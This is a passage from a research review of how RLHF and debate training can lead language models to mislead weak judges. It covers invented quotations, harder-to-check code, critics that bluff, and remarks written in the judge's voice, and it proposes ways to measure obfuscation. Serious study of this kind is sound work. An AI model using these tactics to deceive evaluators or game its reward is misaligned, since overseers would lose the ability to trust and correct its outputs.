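| Evaluators' overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the study as an example. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

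Evaluators judging the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time. Some of these errors may reflect doubt, because the study counted "unsure" as rejecting the answer. Evaluators didn't put in less effort after training. The freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward (p = 0.003), 76% with the general one (p = 0.003) and 90% in programming (p = 0.049). The programming result is the least certain because it rests on ten people.

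As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had people judge the results for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. The arguments about the passages were generally unconvincing, which makes sense because this reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often marked "unsure". In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. The control used the same kind of training with a better reward, so these results suggest that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

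### More convincing arguments and less readable programs

The Llama model made up evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it made up after training was more believable. One question asked what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more funds, and supported it with invented quotations about billions of dollars in benefits to the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. Even if the figures were real, a gain to a national economy wouldn't show that publishers gain. Training also removed some obvious blunders, such as arguments that started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

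The programs changed in a way that comes closer to obfuscation. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, none of which had appeared in training. The wrong programs also had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent routes through a program, which increases with every loop and condition).

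In one problem, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles, each person holding a note worth 25, 50 or 100 rubles, and the program must decide whether the clerk can always give change. A correct program can keep count of the notes in the till. The untrained model's program looked at the notes of the two people just ahead in the queue, even when there weren't two people ahead, and an evaluator spotted that line of code at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but none of its lines looked as suspicious. It passed all five tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator accepted it.

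Another comparison shows how poor readability and easy tests can together mislead evaluators. The untrained model put its main step in a function called "check", where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper functions. Evaluators struggled to follow this code and relied on tests, which it passed. On the full set of APPS tests, the trained model's program, which they accepted, passed only 26.8%, while the untrained model's program, which they rejected, passed 58.3%.

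The training reward came from running two tests, and neither a person nor a model read the code. A confusing program got the same reward as a clear one that passed the same tests, so the code can't have become harder to read because training rewarded the model for fooling people. Instead, the model may have learned to patch together special cases that handle easy inputs, or its style may have drifted because the reward didn't depend on it.

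The programs' success on the evaluators' tests is easier to explain. The selection argument applies here because training favoured programs that pass easy tests, and people write easy tests.

These programs contain hard-to-find flaws, but that doesn't make them obfuscated in the strict sense. An opponent who found one input that breaks the program could show it to the judge, who could run the program and see it fail. Neither would need to understand the code or know which line is wrong. The APPS tests contain at least one such input for every program the study counted as incorrect. The study had no opponent, so it doesn't measure how often one would find such an input unaided. Most arguments in prose have no equivalent of a failing test, so they could more easily be obfuscated in the strict sense.

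### The re-analysis

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025. They ran the original code with the general reward model and, as in the original study, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But in each run, the trained model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. Even the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of them.

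This led them to examine the code, where they found two problems. First, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, before giving it to the model. When they asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story contained enough information to settle the question, it answered no for about 86–88% of them. Second, the two reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. Without the story, they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

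Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process texts that long, so they switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts to make the model reason before answering and to show the reward model which quotations matched the story word for word. The reward increased over training, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

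To test how much the full story mattered, they reran the new setup with the story shortened for the model and withheld from the reward model, as in the original.

| | Model | Story the model saw | Story the reward model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, general reward | Llama 2 | shortened | none | about 52% → about 50% |
| New model and prompts only | Llama 3.1 | shortened | none | stayed close to chance |
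| New model, new prompts, full story | Llama 3.1 | full | full | 49% → 72% |

When Chandna and colleagues changed only the model and prompts, the model learned little, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They write that the reward hacking in the original study was "entirely due" to the missing text. Their ablation doesn't support a claim that strong, because the hacking disappeared while the text was still missing. The newer model, the new prompts, or both together were enough to remove it, but the researchers didn't test the two changes separately. Including the full story does seem to explain most of the gain in accuracy.

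Chandna and colleagues count reward hacking only when the reward rises and accuracy falls. This excludes a model that stays at 50% accuracy while its arguments become more convincing, even though it would mislead more people. The original study's main finding was of this kind, with large rises in approval and little change in correctness. So the ablation doesn't rule out that people would have found the new model's wrong arguments more convincing too, and Chandna and colleagues didn't test this by asking people to judge the arguments.

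The re-analysis re-ran only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward model also lacked the story, so the re-analysis predicts the same problems there, but it did not test this. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, which it gives as one reason for not doing more.

They didn't repeat the programming experiment either, although they found milder problems in it. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. This limit could push a model towards dense code, which might partly explain why the programs became harder to read. In the LessWrong version of the re-analysis, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The re-analysis therefore casts the least doubt on the finding that the programs became less readable, though nobody has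 replicated it.

### The original authors' reply

In a reply included in the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because the study needed an imperfect judge. They withheld the story to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They never told the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They add that popular training software often cuts off long inputs and that many companies may have the same problem, though the largest laboratories probably have the resources to avoid it. They stand by their claim that the sophistry was unintended, but accept that intentionality is a spectrum and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

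The reply is only partly convincing. A judge with no access to the story is weaker than a judge in a hurry. The study's evaluators had the passage for three minutes, long enough to look up a quotation or two. The human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model, didn't have the story, but they had a tool that showed which quotations were real. And shortening the story for the model makes it worse at the task rather than imitating a weak judge.

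Chandna and colleagues also complain that the original paper never mentions these choices. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the story is also missing from the inputs listed for the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader couldn't have worked out from the appendix what either model saw.

### When persuasion displaces accuracy

In the original question-answering experiment, the model saw only a small part of the story. Its reward depended on the question, the chosen answer and the argument, none of which revealed to the reward model what was in the story. The model could therefore earn more reward by arguing more persuasively, but had little chance of doing so by being right more often. Training could raise accuracy only if the right answer also tended to sound more plausible to someone who hadn't read the story.

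The model also had to choose one of the two answers and defend it, even when the text it had seen didn't settle the question. An honest model in the same position would have had to guess and then argue for its guess.

In the original study, the model usually couldn't work out the correct answer, and the judge couldn't reward correct answers. Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems together, so their runs can't show which mattered more. If the original study's control used the same shortened stories, it suggests that the model could still become somewhat more accurate when rewarded for being right, and that the reward models failed to reward even the correct answers the model could work out.

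Stronger evidence that a weak judge is enough comes from mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems, many of which it could already solve. In one experiment, the only reward was the score each solution received from a verifier, a second model that was usually much smaller. They ran each round of training until the model's accuracy dropped below 20%, added the resulting solutions to the verifier's training data, and started again. So a model that can solve a problem may still learn to give wrong solutions if the judge scores them higher.

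Better judges were harder to exploit. The collapse generally took more training in later rounds, after the verifier had learned from earlier failures. Among verifiers up to a hundredth of the model's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the model could no longer exploit them within 8,000 training steps. This fits the run with the full story, where a judge who could check the answer rewarded accuracy and the model learned to answer accurately.

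The original study is therefore better evidence of what training does when a judge can't check the answer than of how often this happens in ordinary training. A developer who notices that a model can't see most of the text will fix the code. But some questions are too hard for both the model and its judge, so the same problem can arise even when the code is correct.

### Correct answers that are hard to check

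Training can also make a model's work harder to check when there is no judge to persuade. In a separate experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct final answers to school maths problems. A program checked each answer against the known solution. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

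The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The main study included 75 evaluators and produced 15,983 judgements. The researchers excluded four evaluators for doing no better than chance. People could reliably judge solutions the model wrote at the start of training, but they were slower and less accurate with later ones, especially for problems the model itself couldn't reliably solve. OpenAI, where the researchers worked at the time, says evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on the later solutions.

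This seems to conflict with the control in Wen and colleagues' study, where training on true correctness had few side effects, but the two studies measured different things. Wen and colleagues looked mainly at how often people accepted wrong outputs, and people may be less willing to accept an output when they can't follow its argument. Kirchner and colleagues measured errors in both directions, including correct solutions that people rejected. Their result shows that solutions became harder to check, not that wrong solutions became more convincing. Another difference is that the maths model used its working to reach the answer, so training could reshape the working in whatever way helped, while the model in the passage task chose its answer first and wrote the argument afterwards.

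Kirchner and colleagues also tried to keep solutions readable. They trained one model in two roles. The "helpful" role earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and the "sneaky" role earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced it. Between rounds, they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. By the end, people found the helpful solutions as easy to check as those from the start of training, and more of them were correct. But the model's accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

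In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid most of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their experiments with smaller models, the translator's solutions were 56.9% accurate, nearly matching the solver's 57.0%, while a single model trained by a method like Kirchner and colleagues' reached 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

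Their method also leaves the translator under some pressure to defend wrong answers. The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. For a wrong answer, it receives −2 if it changes the answer or if its solution convinces the verifier less than the average of four attempts does. If its solution is more convincing than average, the penalty grows with the verifier's score, but with four attempts it can't get as bad as −2. The translator therefore does best with a solution that is slightly more convincing than average, although the penalty does discourage very convincing defences. The method also requires developers to know the right answers during training, which they won't for the questions that most need a judge.

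### Whether these results show intent

The dispute over the word "unintended" is about what the developers intended. Chandna and colleagues argue that using a setup so likely to produce misleading arguments is close to producing them on purpose, while the original researchers reply that they never asked for deception. Neither side tested why the model wrote what it did.

The re-analysis nevertheless bears on the model's intent, perhaps more than was intended. A model lies about an answer only if it believes the answer is false. In most training examples, the Llama model hadn't seen enough of the story to know whether its answer was right, unless the question gave it away. In some runs it chose the same letter almost every time, which also suggests that it wasn't picking false answers to mislead. It seems to have picked a letter by habit and then argued for it as well as it could. These findings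 weaken the study as evidence about ordinary training, but they make it more plausible that the model wasn't lying about its answers.

The invented quotations are harder to explain without intent to deceive. A model that is unsure which answer is right can still represent that a sentence it quotes is not in the text. If it does, and it writes the sentence to make the judge believe it is real, then it intends to deceive the judge about the evidence, though not about the answer. But language models also invent quotations when nobody is judging them, and a model trained mostly on truncated stories may not distinguish what a story says from what it would probably say.

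*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) draws a similar distinction. A model that makes up citations scores well on looking sourced without being sourced, which is enough for reward hacking. Strategic deception would also require the model to represent a difference between what it believes and what it reports, and to act on that difference. Reward and accuracy figures can't show whether it does. Wen and colleagues probed their trained model's internals, and the probe did little better than guessing, but that doesn't prove there was nothing to find.

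The programs passed tests that evaluators wrote later. Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict such tests. A simpler explanation is that these tests resembled the easy ones used in training, so the model's habits still worked. An experimenter could check whether the model anticipates its judge by changing the judge. For example, the experimenter could tell the trained model that its next evaluator will test only very large inputs, then see whether it leaves in different errors.

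The clearest case of hard-to-check work without a motive to deceive is the maths model trained only on final answers. Confusing a reader couldn't have increased its reward, because the reward didn't depend on the reasoning a reader would check. Its training therefore gave it no reason to develop a wish to confuse anyone, although this doesn't prove that it had none.

By comparison, Kirchner and colleagues made deception part of the task in their experiments. They prompted the model in the "sneaky" role to introduce a subtle flaw and not point it out. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single small flaw in otherwise sound reasoning. In one late example, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet. The model divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore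 concluded that they needed four gallons instead of three, and that each flatmate owed $100 instead of $75. An honest mistake could look the same, so the form of a flaw is weak evidence of whether the model meant to include it.

Kirchner and colleagues also showed people both the sneaky solutions and those from the model rewarded only for the verifier's score. People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds, but their judgment of the others did not change significantly. This could mean that a model told to deceive produces subtler flaws than one rewarded only for a high score. However, the comparison comes from a pilot study with ten evaluators, who saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results.

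## Training debaters against each other: whether an opponent removes the pressure

If the opponent exposes hidden flaws, training should not favour arguments that contain them. But the opponent's reward also depends on the judge's verdict, so training may teach it to exploit the judge instead.

Early experiments could test little of this. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy*, trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that these debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A debater assigned the wrong answer is following an instruction to mislead, and it can't learn to give better answers because it doesn't choose them. Experiments from 2026 let a model choose its own answer and then train it against a critic.

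### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

The most detailed of these comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A generator solves a mathematics problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is r, the share of the judge's verdicts that favour it, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

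One model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles with different prompts, and training updates it in both. It can reason privately before writing in either role. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that isn't updated during training. The judge solves about two thirds of the problems on its own. The generator starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes it, so the judge is weaker than the generator for most of the training.

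The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results and to train one comparison model, whose accuracy serves as an approximate ceiling.

| | The judge reads | Reward comes from | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | the solution | the judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | the solution and a critique | the judge | 4 | 74.7% |
| Verified reward (ceiling) | – | a program that checks the answer | 1 | 77.3% |

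Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, since (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. This figure is rough because the ceiling comes from a single run. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

In the baseline, accuracy fell after its peak while reward kept rising. In debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. This difference matters more than debate's two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

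The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. Accuracy alone would be misleading. If 75% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts a random 99% of all answers is right about 75% of the time, but its coefficient is 0. The coefficient also falls both when a generator gets wrong answers accepted and when a critic gets correct ones rejected. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

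Part of that delay may simply come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. These changes would postpone judge hacking even if the critic did nothing. Two findings suggest that the critic did contribute. When the researchers matched generators and critics from slightly different points in training, neither role improved consistently after the 40% mark, so the generator seems to have plateaued rather than just learned more slowly. And when they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, it stayed more reliable in debates that included a rebuttal from the generator than in debates without one. A baseline trained at the lower learning rate would still be a fairer comparison.

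### What the generator learned without a critic

The baseline generator mostly learned crude tricks. It wrote remarks in the voice of the judge or of a critic, though no critic took part. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

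In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the remaining letters be typed in the afternoon? The generator reasoned that any subset of the first seven letters could remain and that letter 9 would be typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. It added several imaginary reviews, including the remark that "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts), and the judge accepted the answer.

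In fact, the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others have gone. If k of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent, so there are

Σ C(7,k)·(k + 2) = 704

possible orders, summing over k from 0 to 7. The judge missed this flaw, but a critic could have exposed it with a single counterexample, such as the order 7, 9, 5.

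After training on only a fifth of the problems, the researchers concluded that skill at persuading the judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at solving them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. This would help explain why crude tricks appear before obfuscated arguments. A remark in the judge's voice works on any problem, so every success reinforces the same habit, but a debater has to build each obfuscated argument from the details of the question.

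Two other attempts to fix the single-player setup failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge chose for reasons other than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps gave a lower peak and a steeper decline.

### Why the critic won without a word limit

With a critic present, the generator no longer showed the hacking seen in the baseline late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic often found real errors. In one case, the generator had to minimise an expression and assumed that a sum could reach a lower bound it had derived. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that, at this bound, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge checked the objection and ruled against the generator.

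But the critic also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With the weakened judge, it bluffed, made up quotations from the solution, and claimed the generator had misread the question. In the preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed.

The critic can tailor its attack to the finished solution, while the generator has to write something that will survive any attack. The critic also benefits because the judge tends to be swayed by length. Once the critic wins nearly every time, the generator gets almost no reward whether it is right or wrong, so it no longer learns from the verdicts to be right. Limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit, restored the balance. The three limits gave similar results, although critics with 150 words were more aggressive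 and sometimes dominated.

The team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accepts that the critic may lie, because the developers would keep only the generator's first answer at deployment. It compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. It raises more concern about the word limit, which could stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. The critique has to be short even when the solution is long, which leaves enough room to name a false step, but perhaps not enough to explain why a long argument is suspect when nobody can say where it fails.

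### When the instructions and the reward disagree

In one of the DeepMind experiments, researchers instructed the generator to deceive the judge and give a wrong final answer. They advised it to solve the problem correctly in private, then add one subtle mistake, such as a sign error, and make the rest of the reasoning rigorous. They didn't change the reward, which was the judge's verdict, so a convincing wrong solution scored as well as a convincing right one.

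The generator's first attempts to deceive were clumsy. It made unexplained leaps, and sometimes mentioned in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. On one problem, it showed that its method found no solution for any of the cases it had tried, then gave 1024 as the answer. Accuracy started much lower than with the ordinary prompt, but as training went on, the generator stopped following the instruction to deceive and accuracy rose to a similar peak. Late in training, its behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a generator given the ordinary prompt.

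According to the researchers, solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. Solutions that ignored the instruction won more often, so training made them more common.

The critic's prompts show the same thing. The usual prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker", told it that its first duty was to the truth, and instructed it to confirm correct solutions. But a critic that confirms a correct solution helps its opponent win and gets almost no reward. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Another prompt told the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics trained with either prompt ended up making the same kinds of attacks.

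| Player | Instruction | What earned reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | give a convincing wrong answer | convincing the judge | solved the problems correctly |
| Critic | confirm correct solutions | getting solutions rejected | rarely conceded, often quibbled |
| Critic, weakened judge | argue for the wrong verdict | getting solutions rejected | invented errors and bluffed |

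The critic in the last row was told to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones, but only the attacks could earn it reward. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors in correct solutions, and the judge often believed them. The generator's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

The reward therefore outweighed the instruction in both cases. The generator was told to deceive but learned to solve problems, and the critic was told to be honest but learned to attack sound work. The critic's result bears more directly on whether misleading arguments need intent, because training produced misleading arguments that the prompt had forbidden, though it doesn't settle whether the critic came to intend them.

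The first result also doesn't show that training removes an intent to deceive. Following an instruction to deceive is different from having learned that aim in training, and the researchers call their experiment a relatively mild test. The reward also favoured honest work only while that was the easier way to win. In the single-player run with the weakened judge, the generator spent about a fifth of training learning to ignore the instruction to deceive. Its accuracy rose, but then it began to hack the judge. It did so more slowly than a generator that had never been told to deceive, possibly because its reward was already high by then. The instruction was therefore not necessary for hacking, and it didn't help in this run.

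Even the ordinary prompt told the generator that it had to convince a judge who might be less capable than itself, so none of these runs shows what happens when a model has no information about its judge.

### A less reliable judge and better solutions

The DeepMind paper contrasts its results with a concurrent experiment in which judge hacking got worse during debate training. That experiment used problems from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition math problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model that could already solve many of the problems. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

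In the longer of its two debate formats, the model proposed a solution, a critic attacked it, the proposer replied and the critic had the last word. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about fifty training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. When a copy of Qwen3-30B acted as judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

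Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weak judge, it ended up between the accuracy of a model trained on the verdict alone and that of a model trained on the true answers. This is possible because training compared eight attempts at each question and rewarded each attempt relative to their average. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the attempts are correct, the average reward is 12.5%, so a correct attempt scores 7.5 points above average and a wrong one 7.5 points below. Training therefore still favors correct solutions, even though the judge rejects most of them. In DeepMind's runs without a word limit, by contrast, accuracy collapsed, which suggests that the critic had removed most of the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions.

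The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the single-player baseline. With the stronger judge, debate and the baseline did about equally well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that critics learn to hack judges than that debate improves solutions. The two studies also differ in several ways. DeepMind's researchers suspect the easier problems mattered, because the Qwen debaters had little left to learn and had to work within a tight limit on their reasoning. DeepMind's tighter limits on critiques may also have mattered.

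### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked at the generator and the critic separately without training either. It used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If there are N answers in the pool and k is an answer's rank, counting up from the worst, the chance of selecting it is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 answers, the one the judge ranks highest has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n therefore imitates selection pressure from training. The group applied the same method to critiques, ranking highest those that lowered the judge's score the most.

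The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge in the main experiments was a weaker open model. The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions on the judge's score alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference on average. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped much more than choosing the most damaging one. Much of the critic's value therefore seems to come from reducing noise in the score.

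DeepMind's researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary experiments, debates against fixed critics did no better than the single-player baseline, and they concluded that training both players together is essential. The results may be compatible, because picking the best of twenty solutions only selects from what the model already writes and can't teach it a trick that works on every question. A generator in training has thousands of chances to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its questions may have been too easy, or its selection too weak, for a stronger critic to matter.

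However it was trained, a critic can help only if it sees something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with untrained debaters on code and visual puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with each solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a balanced accuracy measure, by about 14 to 16 points under the main prompts. The judge accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the other two pairings, nothing changed. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the results can't show which matters more.

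Obfuscated arguments would make both conditions harder to meet. As flaws get harder to find, a critic may lose its advantage over the judge. Or it may still reliably detect that the conclusion is wrong but have no specific claim for the judge to check.

DeepMind's researchers tested something close to this second situation. They froze the generator and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for judging solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect this slow progress occurred because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy. The critic may also have known that an answer was wrong without being able to say where the solution failed. The researchers didn't report how often the critic could name the false step, which would help distinguish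 these explanations.

### What kinds of strategies the debaters learned

| Strategy | Where it appeared | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Writing remarks in the judge's or critic's voice | DeepMind, no critic | crude judge hacking |
| Taking an unjustified shortcut that the judge accepts | DeepMind, mostly without a critic | hard-to-find flaw for that judge |
| Using length, capital letters or made-up quotations | DeepMind critics | crude judge hacking |
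| Condemning every solution, sometimes after endorsing it | MATH critics | crude judge hacking |
| Submitting a wrong program that no critic could make fail | Arcadia Alignment, untrained | hard-to-find flaw |

None of these studies shows an obfuscated argument in the strict sense, one whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort. The program in the last row comes closest. Another program from the same experiments, which a critic broke, is a useful comparison.

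That program had to calculate the average time a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. It used a wrong formula, N·M·(N·M + N − 1), which matched the one sample it had checked. A weak critique went through several small cases and concluded that the formula happened to fit each one. A stronger critique used the case of two arms of length one, giving the true answer as 4 where the formula gives 6, and reduced the program's chance of winning from 59% to zero.

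The critic found a case where the program does fail, but it miscalculated the correct answer, which is 5. The walk takes one step from the centre to reach the first end. It then needs four more on average to reach the other, because every two steps give it an even chance of getting there. The critic still won, and the judge evidently didn't catch the error. A critic's success in debate therefore isn't proof that it has understood the flaw.

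Even the strongest critic failed against the program in the last row of the table. The program had to find the greatest output a factory can afford when each stage of production can use two types of machine. It looked for the cheapest mix with a search that works only if the cost falls to a single low point and then rises. The critic correctly suggested that rounding up to whole machines breaks this assumption, but none of the inputs it tried made the program fail, and it could only claim that some other input would.

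In one small case of this kind, there is a single stage and a budget of 7. One type of machine handles five items and costs 7, and the other handles one item and costs 1. Seven of the cheaper machines can handle seven items, but the program reports a maximum of five. A short script that tried small inputs would soon find a case like this. A critic with no private reasoning and no way to run code couldn't find the flaw, but a slightly better equipped critic would find it easily, so the argument isn't obfuscated in the strict sense.

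Critics also learned a tactic that mirrors obfuscation. One of DeepMind's prompts told the critic that if it found no error, it should direct the judge to the part that most needed checking instead of calling the solution correct, because it might have missed something. In one debate, the critic asked the judge to look closely at a derivative that was correct, and the generator defended it and won. An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument could say little more than this critic did, which leaves the judge with the problem that Barnes and Christiano described.

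The experiments also gave obfuscated arguments little chance to appear. The problems had short solutions and definite answers, so a critic could often solve the problem itself and compare answers. The MATH debaters could write only 768 tokens (roughly 600 words) per turn. Arcadia Alignment's method could select only from what an untrained model wrote, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* applied no selection pressure.

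Even if such arguments had appeared, we couldn't have identified them from the main measurements. DeepMind measured how often wrong answers won, but a wrong answer can win because the critic missed the flaw, the critic ran out of words, or the judge ignored the flaw. Only the first case could involve obfuscation, and only if a critic with far more time would also miss the flaw.

### Measuring the cost of finding a flaw

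To detect obfuscation, researchers would need to measure how much effort a capable opponent needs to locate the flaw, and how that changes over training:

1. Save copies of the generator at regular points in training. From each, collect wrong arguments that the judge accepted, using the same held-out questions every time.
2. Give these arguments to an opponent that doesn't change during the experiment, and tell it that each conclusion is wrong. The strict definition allows the debaters to know this, so the opponent only has to find the false step.
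3. Raise its budget in stages, for instance from one thousand to ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens of reasoning, and record the budget at which it finds the flaw half of the time.
4. Check each claimed flaw independently, since a critic can win with a false calculation. Researchers could hold back a formal version of the argument that a program can check, or ask experts.
5. Give the generator that wrote the argument the same task and budget.

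Longer arguments take longer to check even when they aren't obfuscated, so an opponent's search for a flaw should be compared with blind search, which checks the steps in random order. If exactly one of n steps is false, blind search takes (n + 1)/2 checks on average, or fifty for a 99-step argument. An opponent who finds the flaw after five checks understands something about where such arguments go wrong. If it also needs about fifty, its understanding isn't helping. In the debate about the factors of RSA-2048, which has about a million claims, blind search would take about half a million checks.

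| The judge finds the flaw | The opponent's cost | The generator's cost | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| less often | stays low | any | hard-to-find flaws that debate can expose |
| less often | rises | stays low | flaws the generator can find but the opponent can't |
| less often | rises | rises | obfuscated arguments in the strict sense |

Mistakes could also become harder to find without any pressure from the judge. As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes on easy problems, and those that remain may take more effort to find simply because the problems are harder. To test this, the model trained on a judge's verdicts can be compared with one trained on verified answers, whose reward doesn't depend on persuading anyone. If the effort needed to find mistakes rises equally for both models, the difficulty of the problems is probably the cause. If it rises faster for the model trained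 on the judge's verdicts, selection pressure from the judge is more likely.

DeepMind's debate runs would be a good place to start. Even at peak accuracy, about a quarter of the generator's answers to new problems were wrong, and the transcripts would show how often a critic of equal ability could name the error in 150 words or fewer. Researchers could then give the wrong solutions that won to a stronger critic with no word limit.

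## What models' written reasoning shows about intent

How hard a flaw is to find doesn't show why a debater wrote it, but any plan to mislead might appear in the debater's written reasoning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the debaters reasoned step by step before each turn, in a record that neither the judge nor the opponent could see. Researchers call such a record a chain of thought, or a trace.

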